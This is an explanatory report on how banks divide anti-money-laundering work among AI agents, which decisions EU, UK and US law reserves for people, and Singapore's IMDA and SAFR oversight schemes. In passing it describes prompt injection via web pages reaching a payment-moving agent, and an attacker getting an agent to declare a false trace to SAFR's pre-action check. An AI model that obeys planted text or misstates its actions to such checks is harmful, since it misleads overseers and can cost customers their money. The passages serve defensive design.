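# AI agents in compliance work: who may recommend, route, act or block, and when a person must approve

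## How a compliance workflow is divided among AI agents

Compliance is the work a firm does to stay within the laws that govern its business. Banks, payment companies and other regulated firms employ teams to check who their customers are, watch for suspicious payments and report what they find to the authorities. Some of these firms now give parts of the work to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan steps and use software tools to carry out a task. Several agents may share one case, with one collecting documents, another assessing them and a third acting on the result. The firm must decide how much each agent may do on its own and which steps must wait for a person.

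### What compliance teams do

Much of the research on compliance agents concerns money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as lawful income. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) cites a United Nations estimate that criminals launder 2 to 5 per cent of the world's output each year.

To help prevent money laundering, bank staff establish who a new customer is, what the customer does for a living and where the money will come from, and they assign a risk rating before any payment is made. Monitoring software then checks payments against rules and raises an alert when one matches, for example when a cash deposit exceeds 10,000 dollars. Nie and colleagues report that false-alert rates often exceed 95 per cent in traditional rule-based systems. An alert team therefore spends most of its time closing cases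 about honest customers, which explains much of the interest in automation.

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use under the Bank Secrecy Act, divides the handling of suspicious activity into five components: spotting unusual activity, managing the alerts, deciding whether to report, completing and filing the report, and watching for activity that continues. A large bank may give each component its own department, while a small bank may have one employee handle several. Investigators write up their conclusions, with any recommendation for or against a report, and the findings typically go to a final decision maker, either one person or a committee. Human teams therefore already separate the recommendation from the decision. Separation of duties, the rule that no person or program may complete a sensitive task alone,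 is a stricter form of this practice.

The final document in this process is the suspicious activity report, which a firm must send to the authorities when it suspects money laundering or a related crime. A US bank has 30 calendar days to file it, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and may not tell the customer. The filing period starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when the software raises an alert, so whoever does the review also triggers a legal deadline. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and directs examiners to focus more on the bank's process than on single decisions. Two competent investigators can disagree about the same file, which makes it hard to mark an agent's answers right or wrong.

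The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024, most of which applies from July 2027, requires firms to file a report regardless of the amount involved. The firm's compliance officer sends it to the national financial intelligence unit, the office that receives such reports.

### What an agent is

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent by its parts. A language model does the reasoning, written instructions set out the agent's role, memory keeps information from earlier steps, and tools connect the model to other systems, such as a customer database or a payment system. A firm also limits what the agent may access and logs what it does.

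The parts work together in a loop. *AMLBench* (2026), a collection of real money-laundering incidents on blockchains, comes with a fund-tracing agent whose loop is easy to follow. It starts from a history H₀ that holds only the case: an identifier, the blockchain concerned, the period to search and the first clues. In round t the model produces a decision

aₜ = π(g, D, Hₜ₋₁)

where g is written guidance on tracing funds, D is a list describing the operations available, Hₜ₋₁ is the history so far and π stands for whatever the language model computes from them. The decision is either one or more queries or a final answer. Query results go into the history, and the next round starts from there. The loop ends when the model calls no more tools and produces a valid structured result.

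What this agent can do depends largely on the operations in list D, which look up transactions. If an engineer added an operation that released payments, the same loop with the same model could move money.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which its tools and permissions determine. Autonomy is its freedom to choose its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent with read-only access may be free to investigate in any order, but it cannot change an account. Authority here means what an agent is technically able and permitted to do, as distinct from what its instructions tell it to do. An agent that follows a fixed script but can use a payment tool therefore has little autonomy and a great deal of authority.

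### Sequence, supervisor and swarm

IMDA lists reasons for a firm to use several agents rather than give one agent every tool. Each agent can specialise, the agents can work in parallel, and the firm can set each one's tools and permissions separately. IMDA also describes three simple ways to arrange them.

In a sequence, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. This suits a task with known steps, such as opening an account. But agents also pass on early errors. If the first agent misreads an invoice, every later agent uses the wrong figure.

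In the supervisor pattern, one agent coordinates specialist agents and calls them as it would any other tool. This suits investigations that need different checks in different cases, such as a sanctions check in one and a property search in the next. The supervisor's authority in effect includes whatever its specialists will do on request, so a supervisor with no payment tool can still get a payment released if it is allowed to call an agent that has one.

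In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand work to one another as needed. IMDA recommends this for open-ended tasks with several lines of inquiry, a description that fits tracing money through many accounts. Each agent may see only part of the case, and agents with different goals can work against each other. For example, a customer-service agent might offer refunds to settle complaints while a revenue-protection agent refuses them.

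Many systems mix these patterns. Whatever the mix, tests of each agent alone may not predict how the agents behave together.

### The usual roles

*LLM Agents in Law*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes privacy-compliance systems with separate agents for planning, execution and verification. Anti-money-laundering designs add agents for two more roles, fetching evidence and assessing it, which makes five in total.

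| Role | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Account records, customer file, company registers, news, watchlists | An evidence file |
| Analysis | The evidence file and the firm's policy | A summary, a risk score, a recommendation |
| Routing | The score, the recommendation, the state of the case | The next handler, or a closed case |
| Verification | The evidence file and the draft conclusion | A pass, or a list of faults |
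| Execution | The decision | A change in another system, such as a released payment |

Developers divide compliance work among agents in different ways. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) assigns retrieval and analysis to one agent, which searches the web for bad news about a person, processes the documents and computes a score. The model in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) only makes a recommendation. It must cite its evidence and separate what supports the conclusion from what contradicts it or is missing. The system then alters small facts of the case to check that the recommendation changes sensibly. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) uses a planning agent to route each case to specialist agents based on the suspected crime. *Agentic AI for Financial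 Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) routes work through fixed handovers from one agent to another or to a person.

A bank can also leave out the execution role. At Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, agents extract figures from customers' tax and company documents, draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from, and check the draft. According to IMDA, these agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them and have no authority to make decisions; designated reviewers validate and approve the memo.

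### Four powers: recommend, route, act, block

A role describes a job. It leaves open what the agent can bring about, and for that it helps to distinguish four powers.

An agent recommends when it proposes a decision that has no effect until someone or something else adopts it. It routes when it chooses who or what handles a case next, or closes the case. It acts when it changes something outside itself, such as by releasing a payment or filing a report. It blocks when it stops or holds something that would otherwise happen, such as a payment or the opening of an account.

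An agent that routes cases controls which ones people see. Its routing choices include closing a case and escalating it, which means passing it to a handler with more authority, usually a person. When most alerts are false, most cases are closed, and once an agent closes a case, nobody investigates it for a crime.

Blocking needs its own term because wrongly releasing a payment and wrongly holding one harm different people. If a payment is wrongly released, the money may be unrecoverable, and the victim of the crime bears the loss. If it is wrongly held, the customer may be unable to pay wages or may lose a supplier. The default also determines what happens to a flagged payment when an agent fails to respond. The payment goes out if the default is to send it unless someone stops it, and stays on hold if the default is to wait for a release.

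An agent's name does not determine whether it can recommend, route, act or block. For example, a bank might give its "analysis" agent write access to case records so that it can save its notes. If that access also covers the status field, and the payment system releases any payment whose case has the status "cleared", the agent can act by releasing payments, even if its instructions never mention money.

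An agent can also gain a power through what other software does with its output. The score that Chernakov and colleagues compute is a recommendation as long as an analyst reads it. If a bank's onboarding software automatically refused every applicant above a set score, the same agent would be blocking accounts, even though its tools can only read data.

A step is consequential if it is hard to reverse or if it materially affects a customer's money, access or legal position, or the firm's legal duties. Refusing a payment meets this definition, unlike saving a note. Human approval is a decision that a named person must make before a step can take effect. Reviewing the log the next morning may be useful, but it does not count as approval.

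### An invented example: a 48,000-euro payment

The firm, bank and agents in this example are invented. A furniture maker with nine employees banks in an EU country and usually pays its suppliers between 2,000 and 6,000 euros. In late 2027, after the EU regulation has begun to apply, it orders a payment of 48,000 euros to a company abroad that it has never paid before. The payment triggers an alert, which five agents handle in sequence. The compliance officer transmits any report, but other people see the case only if the routing agent sends it to them. The outcome for the furniture maker can change at seven points in the process.

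1. Ordinary monitoring software, with no language model in it, matches the payment to a rule about large sums and new payees, and pauses it. The pause is already a block. Under a looser rule the money would have left at once.

2. The retrieval agent reads the account history, the customer file, company registers and news, and writes an evidence file. Last month the firm sent the bank a contract for a new cutting machine, which explains the payment. If the agent misses the contract, or attaches a news story about another company with a similar name, every later agent works from the wrong facts.

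3. The analysis agent reads the evidence file and writes a risk score with two recommendations: whether to release, hold or refuse the payment, and whether to report it. Neither has any effect yet.

4. The routing agent reads the score and the recommendations. It can close the alert, which lifts the pause and lets the money go, or escalate the case to a human investigator, or pass it to the verification agent. A closed case skips every later check.

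5. The verification agent compares the draft conclusion with the evidence file and either passes it or sends it back, which lengthens the delay. It can catch a claim that no document supports. It has no way to notice a contract that the retrieval agent never put in the file.

6. If the conclusion is that the payment looks criminal, the execution agent prepares a report and the compliance officer decides whether to transmit it. Refusing the payment would not remove the duty to report, because the European Union's rules cover attempted transactions too.

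7. The execution agent, which has write access to the payment system, releases the payment, keeps it on hold or refuses it. If the bank suspects crime, Article 71, *Refraining from carrying out transactions*, of the same regulation, forbids it to pay before it has reported and complied with any instructions from the authorities. It may then go ahead, after weighing the risks, if the financial intelligence unit sends no contrary instruction within three working days. A mistaken suspicion can thus cost the firm most of a week even when the money goes out in the end.

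If the contract is forged and the payee is a front, releasing the payment quickly may make the money unrecoverable by evening. But if the contract is genuine, a long hold may cause the furniture maker to lose its machine, and the bank may not be free to explain the delay.

A bank that builds such a system needs evidence on whether dividing authority among the agents prevents harm, or whether five agents that rely on one evidence file repeat its mistakes. It also needs evidence on whether human approval catches errors when the approver is reading a file that the agents wrote.

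## Decisions the law reserves for a person

The law limits the authority a bank can give its AI agents. Some laws require a person to take part in particular decisions, and others hold a named officer or the firm itself responsible for the result. The rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States differ enough that an agent could lawfully complete a step in one place but need a person's decision for the same step in another.

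### Automated decisions in EU money-laundering law

The most specific rule is Article 76(5) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies to banks from 10 July 2027. It allows firms to take decisions through automated processes, or through processes that involve AI, on three conditions:

- The system may use only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's rules on customer due diligence, the checks a firm makes on who its customers are and how they use their accounts.
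- Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or reduce the due diligence on a customer.
- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and may challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

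The list of decisions covers occasional transactions but not payments by account holders, which matters for payment monitoring. An occasional transaction is one for a customer with whom the firm has no continuing relationship, such as a money transfer for a walk-in customer. The furniture maker in the invented example has an account, so its 48,000-euro payment is not occasional. On this wording, an agent could hold or refuse the payment with no person involved, although closing the account would require a person. No court has tested this reading because the regulation does not yet apply.

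The item on due diligence also covers changes that follow automatically from a new risk score. If an agent raises a customer's score and other software responds by requiring more documents and checking the account more often, the firm has increased its due diligence, and a person must intervene. The same holds when a lower score leads to fewer checks. A bank whose agents rescore every customer each night could make thousands of these decisions a week, and it would have to work out how people can intervene meaningfully in so many.

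The conditions in Article 76(5) cover any process "involving AI systems", so a bank cannot avoid them by showing that an employee took part.

The condition about data limits what a retrieval agent may pass on. News that the bank collects as part of due diligence probably qualifies. It is less clear that information from another bank does, because a separate chapter of the regulation governs the partnerships through which firms share it. Under Article 75, a firm must make its own assessment of a partner's information before using it to make decisions about a customer. Partners may also share AI output only if the process had "adequate human oversight", which the regulation does not explain.

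The exception for reports leaves some customers with little protection. Article 73 forbids the bank from telling a customer that it has reported a suspicion, or is even analysing one. If an agent has confused the furniture maker's supplier with another company, the furniture maker will not know about the mistake, so any correction has to come from inside the bank or from the authorities.

### Decisions a firm may not outsource

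Article 18 of the same regulation lets firms pay outside suppliers to do compliance work but lists six tasks that firms must keep. Two are approving the firm's own risk assessment and approving its internal policies. The other four are directly relevant to agents: deciding a customer's risk profile, deciding whether to take on a customer or carry out an occasional transaction, reporting suspicions, and approving the criteria for detecting suspicious activity. A firm may hand over reporting only to another regulated firm in the same group and country.

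Many banks will buy their agents from a software company. Under Recital 47, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, buying software does not count as outsourcing as long as the supplier does not perform the legal requirement itself. A bank may therefore run a purchased agent that proposes risk ratings. It is harder to separate supplying software from performing the requirement if the supplier hosts the agent, tunes its thresholds and sends back finished ratings that the bank's systems adopt automatically, because the supplier then comes close to deciding the customer's risk profile. AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, must issue guidelines on outsourcing by 10 July 2027, the day the regulation starts to apply.

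Article 18 reserves these decisions for the firm but does not require a person to make them. A bank's own agent could set risk profiles without breaching Article 18, but Article 76(5) would still require a person's involvement whenever a risk profile changed the level of due diligence.

Reporting comes closer to a personal duty, because under Article 69(6) the compliance officer is the person who transmits reports. It is less clear whether the officer must read each report, since the article does not cover how the officer reaches a decision.

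### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, is an older and broader rule. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is for a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

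Recital 150 of the money-laundering regulation confirms that firms may use automated decisions as Article 22 of the GDPR allows, and that the safeguards of both laws then apply together. The GDPR protects only human beings, so Article 22 covers the furniture maker if he is a sole trader, but not if his business is a limited company. Article 76(5) of the money-laundering regulation refers to "the customer", which suggests that it covers companies too, although the article is headed "Processing of personal data".

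The EU's highest court has limited how far banks can avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on an agent's recommendation. The article covers decisions that are "solely" automated, so the employee's approval could appear to take a decision outside its scope.

### When a recommendation counts as the decision

The case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan, and sends them to lenders. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, one lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its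 clients made the actual decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

The judges reasoned as follows.

1. Article 22 has three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

2. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its recitals include "a measure" that affects someone significantly. The word is broad enough to cover the result of a calculation about a person's creditworthiness.

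3. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone by machine. The judges applied this condition to the making of the score. What a bank employee did with it afterwards made no difference here.

4. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.

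5. Where a score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit, producing it is therefore already a decision under Article 22.

6. The opposite reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the logic of its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not have that information.

An agency therefore may not produce such scores unless one of the three exceptions applies. The CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so scoring without an exception is unlawful even if nobody complains. The judges did not decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring. That question went back to the court in Wiesbaden, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*.

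A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the result depended on a factual finding that the score was a decision because of what banks did with it. The same compliance agent could therefore be recommending at one bank and deciding at another. Its status could also change within one bank. If analysts often disagree with an agent in its first month but hardly ever by its tenth, its recommendations may have become decisions although nobody changed its code or permissions.

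To judge whether an agent plays a determining role, a bank has to measure how often the agent's adverse recommendations lead to a refusal. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 alerts, recommends closing 950 and recommends refusing the payment in the other 50. The analysts accept every closure but refuse only 25 of the 50 payments. They have agreed with the agent 97.5 per cent of the time, which sounds like rubber-stamping, but only half of the adverse recommendations led to a refusal. The Wiesbaden court's finding concerned what happened to people with bad scores, and on that measure this agent does not play a determining role. If the analysts had refused all 50 payments, it might well play one. The judges gave no percentage at which a role becomes determining.

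The ruling may not carry over to a bank's internal agents. In SCHUFA one company produced the score and another used it, and the judges tied the risk of circumvention to there being three parties. When one bank runs the agent and employs the analyst, it holds all the information the customer might ask for, so the gap in step 6 mostly disappears. But steps 2 to 5 do not depend on there being two companies, and a careful bank would assume that they apply. A harder problem is that a high rate of refusals could mean either that the analysts are following the agent blindly or that they are checking every case and finding the agent right. The judgment contains no test for telling these apart.

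### The AI Act and its two-person rule

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes human oversight in more detail than the other laws, but its oversight duties apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

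Article 14(5) goes further, but only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on an identification by the system until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover checking that a new customer's face matches their passport photograph, which is the usual use of biometrics in banking.

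Most anti-money-laundering tools are not high-risk under the Act. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and monitoring payments for money laundering is not among them. The main entry for banking covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. An agent could still be high-risk because of its other uses, for example if the bank used the same risk score in its lending decisions. An agent that only investigates payments would not be high-risk, even if it had the power to hold them.

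The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The money-laundering regulation will therefore require meaningful human intervention for almost five months while Article 14 is not yet in force.

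The Omnibus also weakened a duty that covers every firm using AI, whatever the level of risk. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, which is easier to prove but gives less assurance that the person doing the review understands AI well enough.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, a firm must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

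The Act also lifted the general ban on letting a machine alone take significant decisions about individuals. A UK bank may now do so if it tells the person, hears their side, provides human intervention on request and lets them contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They also apply where the bank's legal ground for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", a category that includes preventing crime. These rules would cover some tools for detecting fraud and money laundering, although a bank can often rely on its legal obligations as the ground instead.

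The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers may make regulations on what counts. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, addressed this under the earlier law in its *Guidance on AI and data protection*. It expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation, look at all the available input data, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment, but it does not bind them.

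Of the three legal systems, the UK's imposes the clearest personal duty for reports of suspicion. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require a firm to appoint an individual as its nominated officer. When a colleague passes on a suspicion, the officer must consider it and decide whether there are grounds to report it. The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it a crime for the officer to approve a transaction they suspect is money laundering, unless the National Crime Agency has consented or a time limit has passed.

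These duties begin when information reaches a person. If an agent reads a file and closes the alert, there may be no person who has a suspicion to report, and the 2002 Act has no rule for information that only software has read.

### The United States

US Treasury rules require a bank to file a suspicious activity report when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves certain kinds of wrongdoing. The rules do not require a person to make this decision, although the manual for US bank examiners describes having a final decision maker as normal practice.

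The Bank Secrecy Act requires each bank to designate a compliance officer. Since 2021 it has also required that "persons in the United States" who are accessible to regulators remain responsible for the compliance programme and carry it out. In US statutes "person" usually includes companies, so the phrase does not settle whether an agent may decide on its own.

Individuals can still be penalized for a compliance failure. The Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, pursued Thomas Haider, a former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, over compliance failures, including reports the company never filed. In 2016 a federal court in Minnesota refused to dismiss the case and accepted that an officer could be personally liable. Haider settled in 2017, agreeing to pay $250,000 and accept a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer firms.

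The law also shields banks and their staff from lawsuits over the reports they file. Missing a report is therefore much riskier for them than filing an unnecessary one, and a bank that tunes its agents to limit its own legal risk will tend to report honest customers. Federal law gives those customers no general right to a human decision comparable to the right in Article 22.

### The 48,000-euro payment under each set of rules

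If the furniture maker's bank ran the same five agents in each place, the steps would divide as follows. The EU column assumes that the money-laundering regulation already applies.

| Step | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the payment | No person required | No person required | No person required |
| Close the alert | No express rule | Nominated officer decides, but only if a colleague has passed on a suspicion | No express rule |
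| Increase checks on the customer | Meaningful human intervention | No express rule | No express rule |
| Report a suspicion | Compliance officer transmits the report | Nominated officer decides | Bank files; no human decision-maker required |
| Release the payment despite a suspicion | Bank must report first and follow any instructions; no person specified | Nominated officer, after official consent or a time limit | A report does not in itself stop the payment |
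| Refuse the payment | GDPR Article 22 may apply to a sole trader | Human intervention on request may apply to a sole trader | No general federal rule |
| Close the account | Meaningful human intervention | Human intervention on request for a sole trader | No general federal rule |

The retrieval, analysis and verification agents can work without a person in all three places, as long as nobody treats the analysis agent's score as the decision. Agents are also largely free to close alerts, which is how most cases end. The laws reserve rarer decisions, such as closing an account, for a person, and contain much less about closing alerts.

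A bank is still responsible for the alerts that its agents close. Article 69 of the European Union's money-laundering regulation covers cases in which a firm has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a crime, and requires the firm to assess transactions against any relevant information in its possession. If the retrieval agent saved a document showing that the furniture maker's supplier was a front, the bank possessed that document, whether or not an employee opened it. Article 77 requires the bank to keep a record of each assessment for five years, including those that did not lead to a report, so a supervisor can later see what information the agent had.

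### What makes intervention meaningful

The EU money-laundering regulation requires meaningful human intervention without defining it. The stated purpose is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, which a person cannot do if they cannot change the outcome or see only a score. European data-protection authorities took a similar view of the GDPR in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

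It is less certain when the person must intervene. Article 76(5) makes a decision "subject to" human intervention, which need not mean approval in advance. A bank might argue that a next-day review is enough if the reviewer can still reverse the decision. That argument is weak for a refused account, since the applicant may have gone elsewhere by then, and stronger for a request for extra documents. The regulation also has no rule on whether a person must check every case or may check a sample, or on how many cases one reviewer can handle in an hour.

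Levitina (2024), writing on the GDPR and the AI Act, argues that the law should set criteria for the competence, knowledge and moral character of reviewers who intervene. Article 13 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation already does this in part, by requiring firms to assess and regularly reassess the skills, knowledge and integrity of employees who take part in compliance. It does not mention skill in finding a machine's mistakes, which may differ from skill in investigating crime.

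Even an experienced analyst with full authority to release the furniture maker's payment might read only the evidence file the agents compiled. No rule in any of the three legal systems settles whether such a review is meaningful.

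## What supervisors and industry guidance recommend

Non-binding guidance for firms goes further than the law in describing which of an agent's steps should wait for a person. Most schemes sort actions into those the agent may take on its own, those that need approval and those the system should refuse. The two most detailed schemes come from Singapore. IMDA wrote its framework for every industry. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, joined with banks and payment companies to publish Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which is specific to finance.

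Singapore's minister for digital development launched the IMDA framework in Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5, released in May after more than 60 companies commented, added material on automation bias and on systems with several agents.

### Judging the risk of an action

IMDA judges risk by how much harm an error would do and how likely it is. The harm depends on how much error the business can tolerate, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can write as well as read, and whether anyone can undo what it does. An error is more likely if the agent plans its own steps, handles a complex task, reads material from outside the firm, or interacts with many other agents.

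In a compliance workflow, one agent may be more likely to go wrong while another can do more harm. The retrieval agent in the furniture maker's case can only read, but it reads web pages that anyone could have written. These may contain a prompt injection, which is text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. The execution agent reads almost nothing from outside, but it moves money. A bank that rated each agent alone might find both acceptable and overlook that the first agent's mistakes reach the second. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which the firm maps every route that untrusted data can take through the system. Here the route runs from a web page to the evidence file, then to the risk score, and then to the payment system.

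IMDA also points out that a change may be hard to reverse because it triggers further obligations. This matters in compliance. At a US bank, someone can delete a note that calls a customer's activity suspicious, but the finding behind it may already have started the 30-day period for filing a report.

### Four levels of human involvement

A firm that has judged the risk can decide how closely people should take part. IMDA describes four levels:

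- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent stops only at critical steps or when something fails, for example before a payment above a set amount.
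- **Agent operates, human observes.** Nobody approves anything in advance, though someone may audit the actions later.

Amazon's architecture guidance for its cloud customers uses three tiers: the agent acts alone, acts and notifies a person, or waits for a person's approval. In the second tier, the notification may let someone limit any damage, but no one has to approve the action.

IMDA lists four triggers for human approval. The first is high-stakes actions, including editing sensitive data and anything that may create legal liability. The second is irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments. The third is atypical behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the task. The fourth is any trigger that users may set themselves, such as purchases above a certain price.

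Some of these triggers fit compliance work badly. Nearly everything a compliance team does may create legal liability, including closing an alert. If a bank required approval for every closure, its staff would have to read all the false alerts the agents were meant to handle. The trigger for atypical behaviour covers the agent's behaviour, not the customer's. A payment of 48,000 euros is unusual for the furniture maker, but an agent that processes it in the normal way has done nothing atypical, so a bank that wants a person to review unusual payments has to write that rule itself. User-defined triggers suit an agent that shops or pays on a customer's behalf, but a bank is unlikely to let the customers it monitors decide when a person reviews their payments.

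In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a company that automates office work, used such criteria to sort internal IT requests into tiers. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not work on the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

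An audit two weeks later can still correct mistakes in the lowest tier because every action in it is reversible. A bank can reopen a closed alert as easily as Dayos can reset a password again. But if closing the alert released a payment, reopening it does not bring the money back. Closing an alert therefore belongs in a higher tier when it releases a payment than when the money has already left.

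The third question, whether review is realistic, also needs care. At Dayos, the answer helped determine how much autonomy the agent got. In a bank, the steps that are hardest to review individually are the most numerous, especially closing alerts. A bank that gave agents more autonomy wherever review was impractical would be doing so because of its staffing, not because the risk to customers had fallen.

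An approval can also outlast the action that prompted it. In CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a type of command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the software can require approval again. When a bank employee approves a payment to a new supplier, the bank must likewise decide whether the approval covers only that payment or every future payment to that supplier. The broader approval would help a fraudster who had already got one small invoice through.

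### SAFR's check before each action

SAFR argues that the number and speed of agents' decisions "make traditional per-action oversight operationally impossible", according to a passage that Akka, a software vendor, quotes from the paper. SAFR therefore puts software between the agent and the systems it acts on, and that software refers only some actions to a person.

MAS published the 22-page paper on 3 July 2026 with eight industry members, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) describes in some detail how the paper's check works. Boksic's employer, Treblle, sells software that a firm could use to implement parts of the check.

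1. The agent declares what it wants to do. It submits a "governance envelope" that contains the type, scope and details of the action, together with a trace of the tools it called, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed.

2. The software looks the agent up in a registry. It evaluates nothing else until it has established which agent is asking.

3. It compares the action with the agent's mandate, meaning the authority the firm has given it, and with the firm's other controls. Some controls give a definite answer, such as a limit on the amount. Others are estimates, such as a judgement of how good the evidence is.

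4. A component called the disposition engine picks one of four outcomes. "Deny" stops the action, "escalate" sends it to a person, and "auto-execute" lets it run. "Observe" also lets it run but flags it for monitoring, as Fintech News Singapore explains.

5. A log that nobody can alter unnoticed stores the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome with its basis, and the time each stage took.

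Five factors determine the outcome in step 4: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how new or unusual it is. Each firm sets its own thresholds. Boksic adds that a firm needs records of what its agents normally do to detect an unusual action, and a bank that has just installed agents will not have those records.

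SAFR describes escalation to a person in today's systems as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors. Such an alert can go unread while a customer waits.

Boksic acknowledges a weakness in the envelope. An attacker who plants instructions in a document might get the agent to declare a trace that is false but consistent. Boksic proposes comparing the declared trace with an independent record of the traffic between systems. This would expose a false declaration but not an incomplete search. If the retrieval agent missed the furniture maker's contract, its trace would still be accurate and would match the independent record.

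SAFR is not a supervisory expectation. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it "does not constitute regulatory guidance" and does not anticipate any, so a bank in Singapore is not required to follow it. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, arguing that earlier MAS projects on AI also began as voluntary work with industry and now shape what the supervisor discusses with firms. This is a prediction based on past practice, and MAS has not committed to asking firms about SAFR.

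The paper lists compliance triage, the sorting of alerts, as one of five uses. Firms have already applied SAFR to related work, including agents that review documents and write structured assessments for compliance staff, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026).

### What supervisors themselves expect

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) set out its expectations in its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, issued on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet the sections on governance and risk assessment, and until 7 October 2028 to meet the rest, which include human oversight, according to Lianhe Zaobao's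 *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*.

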